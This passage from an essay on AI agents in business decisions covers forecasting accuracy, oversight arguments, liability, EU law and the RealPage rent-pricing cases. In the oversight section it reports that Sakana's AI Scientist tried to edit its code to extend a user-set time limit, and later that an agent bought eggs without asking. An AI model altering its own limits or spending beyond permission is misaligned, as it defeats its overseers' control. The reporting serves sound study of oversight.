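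*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. According to a summary by Chakravorti and colleagues, people improved accuracy when conditions were more stable and the forecast was further ahead. The AI did best alone when demand was highly uncertain and the forecast was for the near future. Perhaps people overreact to volatile sales but understand slow changes, though the summary doesn't establish the cause.

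More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better business results. Chakravorti and colleagues also describe a bakery where AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but lowered sales. Someone still had to decide how many unsold loaves to accept to avoid running out when customers wanted bread.

### What a person may still know

*Private and local information* is the most obvious advantage. The manager might hear from a delivery driver that a rival's warehouse has flooded. But agents are getting better at using this kind of news. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language-model agent does the planner's job of adjusting a statistical forecast for promotions, competitors and special events, and must give evidence for each change. An agent that can read the firm's emails may learn about the flood from them, which would leave the manager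 with an advantage only in information nobody has written down.

Even then, what she knows may be more useful than her forecast. The models beat the managers in the Kickstarter contest when both had the same information, so she may do better to tell the agent about the flood and let it estimate the effect on sales. But she should check that this helps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy the same or improved it.

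*Conditional questions*, such as "If we cut the price, what happens?", are closer to what an owner wants to know than ordinary forecasting questions are. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected better measurements within a few months.

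A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose a shop sells 100 heaters in a cold week and 40 in a warm one, and a price cut always adds 20. The owner has mostly cut prices when sales were slow, in eight of ten warm weeks and two of ten cold ones. Average sales were therefore 72 in weeks with a cut and 88 in weeks without. A forecaster who knows only these averages would correctly expect lower sales in a week with a cut, but the owner would be wrong to conclude that cuts reduce sales.

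Comparing weeks with the same weather controls for the weather's effect. Alexander explains that an AI could do this for many factors at once, whereas ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast separately. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

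The manager can help by remembering why the shop cut its prices, which the sales records may not show. The owner could also measure the effect directly by cutting prices in a few randomly chosen branches. In a strategic decision, though, the result may not hold for a wider cut, because a rival who ignores a cut in two branches may respond to one in all 20.

Forecasts of *distant and unprecedented events* are harder to test because the outcomes take longer to learn. The contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. AI's own progress is a rare example of something new that forecasters have followed for years, and Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. Both people and machines made this mistake, so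 it doesn't suggest that people are better at forecasting such events. People did do better than machines over longer horizons in the retail experiment, but in stable conditions rather than unprecedented ones.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest that people may contribute most by choosing the question, gathering information beforehand and acting on the forecast afterwards. Their contest couldn't test the value of choosing the question, because the researchers chose it for everybody. The argument is still attractive, because when a forecast costs only a few dollars, knowing what to ask is scarcer than the forecast itself. An owner who asks only whether a rival will match a price cut won't discover that customers would have preferred faster delivery. An agent could suggest asking about delivery, but the owner has to decide whether the answer matters to her.

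### If people stop forecasting

Some of the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from people. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. According to *The copier line*, the models typically score 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. With the price they score 68.1, which is still below the 70.9 they would get by submitting the price unchanged. The best AI systems do much more research of their own, but a market would be of little use if everyone in it only copied the price.

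Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why prices can reflect only part of the available information. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering information, so nobody would gather any, and prices would have none to reflect.

Suppose an investor spends £5,000 visiting shops and learns that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. If she can buy 1,000 shares before the price moves, she makes £12,000, or £7,000 after the cost of the research. But if fast agents notice her buying and push the price up after she has bought 300 shares, she makes £3,600, which is £1,400 less than she spent. She won't do the research next time, so the agents will no longer have her trades to copy.

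AI also makes some information much cheaper to gather, which should improve prices. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen and colleagues describe research by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news. Returns became less predictable as more investors adopted language models, as one would expect if prices now absorb the news faster. The danger is greater for information that people have to collect in person, because its cost doesn't fall when software gets cheaper.

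Replacing people with many similar agents also leaves fewer independent opinions. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of *ρ*, the error variance of their average is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* times that of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 agents' forecasts reduces the variance only to 0.802 times that of a single forecast, while averaging two equally accurate forecasts with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 0.5 times. Chen and colleagues cite a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone.

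One proposal is to redesign markets so that people and agents both have reason to contribute. These markets would pay for new evidence and count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. In the accompanying simulation, a monitoring agent that was paid for every report flooded the market with repeats. Under that rule, 2.22 contracts per simulated world paid out on the wrong outcome, compared with 0.80 when the market paid only for new evidence.

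They also tried collecting orders and filling them together at one price, so that speed mattered less. This turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2 when the other traders were simple programs. When Claude agents took part, slow traders still lost slightly on average. No one has tested the proposal with real people yet, and its obvious drawback is that traders find fixed rules easier to understand than rules that learn.

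Chen and colleagues accept that a market is the wrong tool when people will share what they know without payment. The retailer can ask her branch managers for their forecasts before they see the agent's, and record which managers turn out to be right when they disagree with it.

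## Who should decide and who must answer

Even if the retailer's records eventually show that none of her managers forecasts better than the agent, she could still want a person to make some decisions, and the law would sometimes require it. Three arguments support keeping someone involved: people catch errors, somebody must be answerable for the result, and the people affected by a decision should set its aims. Each calls for a different person in a different job, so a firm needs to know which argument it is relying on.

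### People catch errors

The argument from performance has three premises: that the agent makes some errors that matter, that a person catches enough of them to outweigh the cost of her time and the good decisions she makes worse, and that nothing cheaper, such as a price floor, would catch the same errors.

The second premise is the weakest. In the earlier pricing example, a one-minute review stopped paying for itself once the agent's error rate fell below about 0.9%. Review may still be worthwhile, because owners give better agents bigger decisions and a manager sometimes knows things the agent doesn't. But the case for a reviewer then depends on evidence that she helps, and that evidence may change as agents improve.

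Even an attentive reviewer will miss an error if she reads only what the agent gives her. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Somebody had to look up the judgment to be sure the quotation was false. Similarly, a manager can't confirm a rival's price without looking at the rival's website.

Li and colleagues also work out how far apart checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that all the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the owner wants that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest run she can allow between checks is ln *τ* / ln *p* steps, rounded down.

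| Chance that each step is right | Steps between checks for a 50% target | Steps between checks for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

Li and colleagues would add a check before any irreversible action, such as a payment. Using the formula requires a realistic value of *p*, which is hard to get for a strategic decision because rivals change their behaviour. As *p* rises, though, the owner needs a reviewer less often.

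### Somebody must be answerable

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on the reviewer's accuracy:

- When an agent's decision harms somebody, a person or firm must answer for it, because the agent can't.
- It is fair to blame people only for harm they could have prevented.
- So somebody must have real control over what the agent does.

The second premise holds for blame and punishment, but the law often doesn't apply it to compensation, which a firm can owe even if nobody reviewed the decision. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, however carefully it chose and trained him. This is fair because the employer profits from the deliveries and decides how many vans to run, but it would be unfair to punish the dispatcher who happened to be on duty.

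The conclusion also doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. Li and colleagues draw on a theory of "meaningful human control", under which the system must respond to human reasons and its behaviour must be traceable to someone involved in its design or use who understands it and its effects. A manager who approves 4,000 prices a day might meet neither condition, while an owner who tests her agent, sets a price floor of £24 and can withdraw the agent at any time could meet both without looking at Thursday's prices.

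### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut and cut the flow of cooling water. Many accounts blamed the operators, though the designers had chosen what the light would show.

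The person blamed can also be partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had clearly failed at her job, but Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and left one person to watch a car that usually needed no help.

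The accountability argument fails this test if a firm uses it to justify a reviewer without real control. The manager with seven seconds per price couldn't have prevented most of the errors, so it would be unfair to blame her under the argument's second premise. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents are in a similar position. They quote OpenAI assuring users of its agent that "you're always in control", and reply that control requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having a way to change it, and stepping in early enough.

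Passi and Singh use the AI Scientist, a research system made by Sakana AI, as an example of how oversight can fail. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who had set that limit might have believed it was still in force. Passi and Singh want developers to provide usable records and controls, and the firms that deploy agents to give overseers enough time, training and authority. A firm could start by checking whether its reviewer can reject half of an agent's proposed prices without being penalised.

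In a 2022 paper on 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring their review can make a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a lender's scoring software wrongly rejects many self-employed applicants. After critics object, the lender has a person confirm each rejection. The software still makes the same mistakes, but the lender can now say that a human makes every decision.

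A reviewer who rescues even a few of those applicants does some good, which is a reason to keep review. Green would not abolish it, but he wants an institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Public agencies can submit that evidence for public approval, which a private business would rarely do. Still, it seems right that anyone who presents a reviewer as a safeguard should have to test her, for instance with planted errors.

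### Who sets the goal?

A third argument would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake. Somebody has to choose whether a landlord should prefer full buildings or higher rents, because a better forecast can't reveal the answer. The people who will live with the choice have a strong claim to a say in it, and an agent that chose for them would take that say away.

Li and colleagues offer an ambitious version of this argument in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They first note that if two runs of an agent leave identical records, a program that reads only the records must give the same verdict on both, even if the agent kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. They also prove that no program can tell, for every possible agent, whether that agent will keep its goal forever, because such a program could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. They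 conclude that any AI system meant to serve people needs human judgement to authorise and revise its goals.

Li and colleagues show mathematically that some checks need information from outside the record, but they accept that a sensor or a database could supply it. A person who reads only the same record would be no better able to make those checks than the program. Human judgement is indispensable in their account because they consider only systems that serve human purposes and whose goals trace back to people. That's a reasonable moral starting point, but the mathematics doesn't establish it. The paper is recent and seems to have drawn no published criticism yet.

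A harder objection is that an agent might predict what people would want after careful thought better than they could themselves, which would seem to make asking them unnecessary. One reply is that a government able to forecast an election perfectly would still have to hold it, because the vote gives the winner the right to govern. This reply works well for goals that affect many people, but it is less convincing for a shopper whose agent correctly guesses which kettle she wants, since she loses little by not being asked and can overrule the agent next time.

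The argument also leaves open whose goals count. Li and colleagues distinguish the principal, who may set the goal, from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve. They leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. If software sets rents, the landlord is usually the principal, and a manager who approves each rent works for the landlord. Her approval gives the tenants no say, so they have to rely on legislatures and courts.

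### What the law requires of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

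Most economic decisions fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and some decisions about hiring and dismissing workers. It exempts fraud detection, such as the bank's decision about a card payment, and doesn't include ordinary pricing, share trading or purchasing.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

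| What the agent does | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person's credit | Covered | Covered if the score largely decides the loan |
| Prices a person's life insurance | Covered | Probably covered |
| Sets one kettle price for everybody | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trades shares for a fund | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bargains with another firm | Not covered | Not covered |

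Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who has no influence on the decision. European regulators say that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee copy the score onto a form.

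Article 14 does not apply yet. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act suits agents. It sorts systems mainly by their intended use and assumes that their risks stay fairly stable, but an agent can take on new tasks as it works. For example, a shop's general-purpose agent might start deciding which customers can pay in instalments, which its owner never planned and which may count as credit scoring. They also argue that the oversight duties don't fit systems meant to work largely without people.

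The UK's Senior Managers Regime matches the accountability argument more closely. It requires banks and most other financial firms to give named senior managers responsibility for particular areas. If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a botched computer migration, partly because he hadn't done enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready.

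That case should worry the many UK financial firms that rely mainly on their AI suppliers' assurances. The regime doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, and it holds somebody with power over budgets, staff and suppliers responsible, which is fairer than blaming the person at the screen. However, taking "reasonable steps" can turn into collecting paperwork, and the regime doesn't apply to shops.

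### When an agent's promise binds its owner

A principal may also have to keep promises that nobody at the firm knew about. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The model law dates from 1999, but its official commentary mentions the possibility of programs that act autonomously and leaves courts free to extend the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

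Suppose the retailer tells her agent to pay no more than £21 a kettle, and it agrees to £25. If the supplier had no reason to know about the limit, she will probably have to pay the £25. The rule is much the same in many countries. The model law lets an individual cancel after making a mistake with somebody else's electronic agent if the system gave her no chance to correct it. This right to cancel covers a person's own slip, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but it is less clear whether it covers a mistake by her own agent.

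In 2017, after a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program run by the firm B2C2 sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 a Singapore court held that the contracts were binding. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach will be harder to use with an agent that works out its own strategy after the programmer has finished.

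Firms may also have to answer for what an agent tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The ruling was based on careless misinformation, not a contract, and it doesn't bind other courts. Li and colleagues draw the broader lesson that an institution must answer for any standard its system states.

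In each of these cases, the principal's private limits and intentions did little to protect it from an outsider who relied on the agent. The owner who wants a £21 limit should therefore either use software that blocks higher offers or tell suppliers about the limit.

### Price-fixing without a meeting

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If two heater shops' programs separately learn to charge £55, no person has agreed to anything, and the shops have probably not broken that law. Prosecutors have a better chance when competitors use the same software.

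RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that each landlord agreed with RealPage to share confidential data, including new leases and occupancy, and to use software that based its recommendations on competitors' data. Under the government's theory, these separate agreements met the Sherman Act's requirement of an agreement, even if the landlords never agreed on a rent with each other. The complaint also alleges that the software's "guardrails" pushed rents above the competitive level.

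In the settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check its compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing.

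The settlement also bars RealPage from stopping or hindering landlords who want to reject a recommended rent, and each landlord must set its own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against the landlord Willow Bridge would also ban the company from using outside software that requires or rewards acceptance, and would require a named compliance officer to carry out audits each year.

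These terms should make it easier for landlords to set rents independently, but they give landlords no reason to set lower rents. The pricing experiments showed that putting a person in charge of prices doesn't always lower them.

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute accepted the settlement's aims but questioned whether its terms would achieve them. A harsher critic told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the government told the court the deal fully resolved its concerns. A judge has since approved the settlement, but WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina is continuing its own case.

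The critics have a point about public data. The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high in simulations used only prices that any competitor could see, so the settlement's ban on confidential data wouldn't have stopped them. The ban does make it harder for one company to coordinate thousands of landlords through information they would normally keep from each other, which was the problem in this case.

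Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements. A landlord that follows a program's recommendation can therefore still have to pay for the result. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that, in a related 2026 ruling, the judge let five attorneys general seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whose claims the private settlements had already covered.

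Using the same pricing software doesn't by itself make competitors liable under antitrust law. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software but hadn't pooled confidential data through it.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, reaches further. It covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, even if the data is public. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But two shops that each train their own agent would probably still fall outside the law, because they share neither an algorithm nor an agreement.

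New York went further still for rented homes with a law that took effect on 15 December 2025. According to Multifamily Dive, it was the first state to ban landlords from using pricing algorithms to set rents. RealPage sued, and its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) described its recommendations as advice, which would make the law a restriction on speech. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win on that point and granted a preliminary injunction in 2026. The order blocks part of the law for now, and New York has asked the judge to reconsider.

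RealPage's argument that its software gives advice depends on a person making the final decision. The argument would be much harder to make if the software set rents directly. Leaving the decision to the landlord may therefore give the software's maker some legal protection, even if the landlord nearly always accepts the recommendation.

Disclosure rules have fared better in court so far. A separate New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law firm Clark Hill reports that this requirement survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, which has appealed. The notice may encourage a customer to look elsewhere, though it doesn't lower the price.

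### Instead of a reviewer for every decision

*Strict liability* makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In an invented example, the retailer's agent sometimes cancels orders after suppliers have packed them, which costs suppliers an average of £2 an order. A check costs the retailer 50p an order and halves the suppliers' average cost to £1. Under a negligence rule, she pays for the check and owes suppliers nothing, so she places any order worth more than 50p to her. An order worth 60p leaves her 10p better off but costs suppliers £1. Under strict liability she must also pay that £1, so she places only orders worth more than £1.50.

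Liability gives the owner a reason to supervise her agent without telling her how. But it does little good if she can't pay, and it works badly when many agents cause a loss together. If 10,000 agents sell at once and the market falls, it's hard to work out how much each owner owes. Lawmakers also have to divide liability between owners, who choose how to use an agent, and developers, who can fix its faults. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a shop's loss when its agent overpays.

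*Insurance* can cover claims that owners can't pay, and insurers may charge less to a firm that has tested its agent and fitted a kill switch. But agents can fail together. Suppose 10,000 shops each face a 1% chance a year of a £50,000 claim, so that a fair premium is £500. If their agents fail independently, total claims will usually be close to £5 million a year. If the agents all run on the same model and fail only when a bad update breaks every one of them, claims will be zero in most years and £500 million in about one year in 100. The fair premium is still £500, but few insurers could survive a year in which all the agents failed.

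Both systems need registration, because a supplier who has lost money has to find out whose agent placed the order, and there is currently no general way to do so. A register wouldn't prevent harm by itself, and owners with bad intentions would be the least likely to sign up.

An authority could also license agents to act only within tested limits, as trading rules partly do already. Chen and colleagues favour designing rules for a whole market, including limits on exposure, fixed times for updates and a right to dispute an outcome. They would let software gather evidence about how a contract should pay out but leave contested interpretations to people. Market-wide limits can address herding, which a reviewer inside one firm can't see, but a badly chosen limit affects everyone in the market.

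In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, suggests controlling agents through their access to money. He proposes registered wallets, spending caps, alerts for unusual payments, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. (He was writing on a staff blog, so this isn't the Bank's policy.) Banks and card networks already screen payments for money laundering, and much of that work passes through a small number of firms. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A $20 cap would have blocked the purchase without anyone having to monitor the agent.

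Agents might try to avoid such controls by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most of what they would buy still involves ordinary money, so authorities could watch the exchanges that convert between the two. An agent that uses its owner's card is probably harder to spot. Payment controls would also do nothing about the two heater shops, because an agent that only sets prices doesn't need to spend money.
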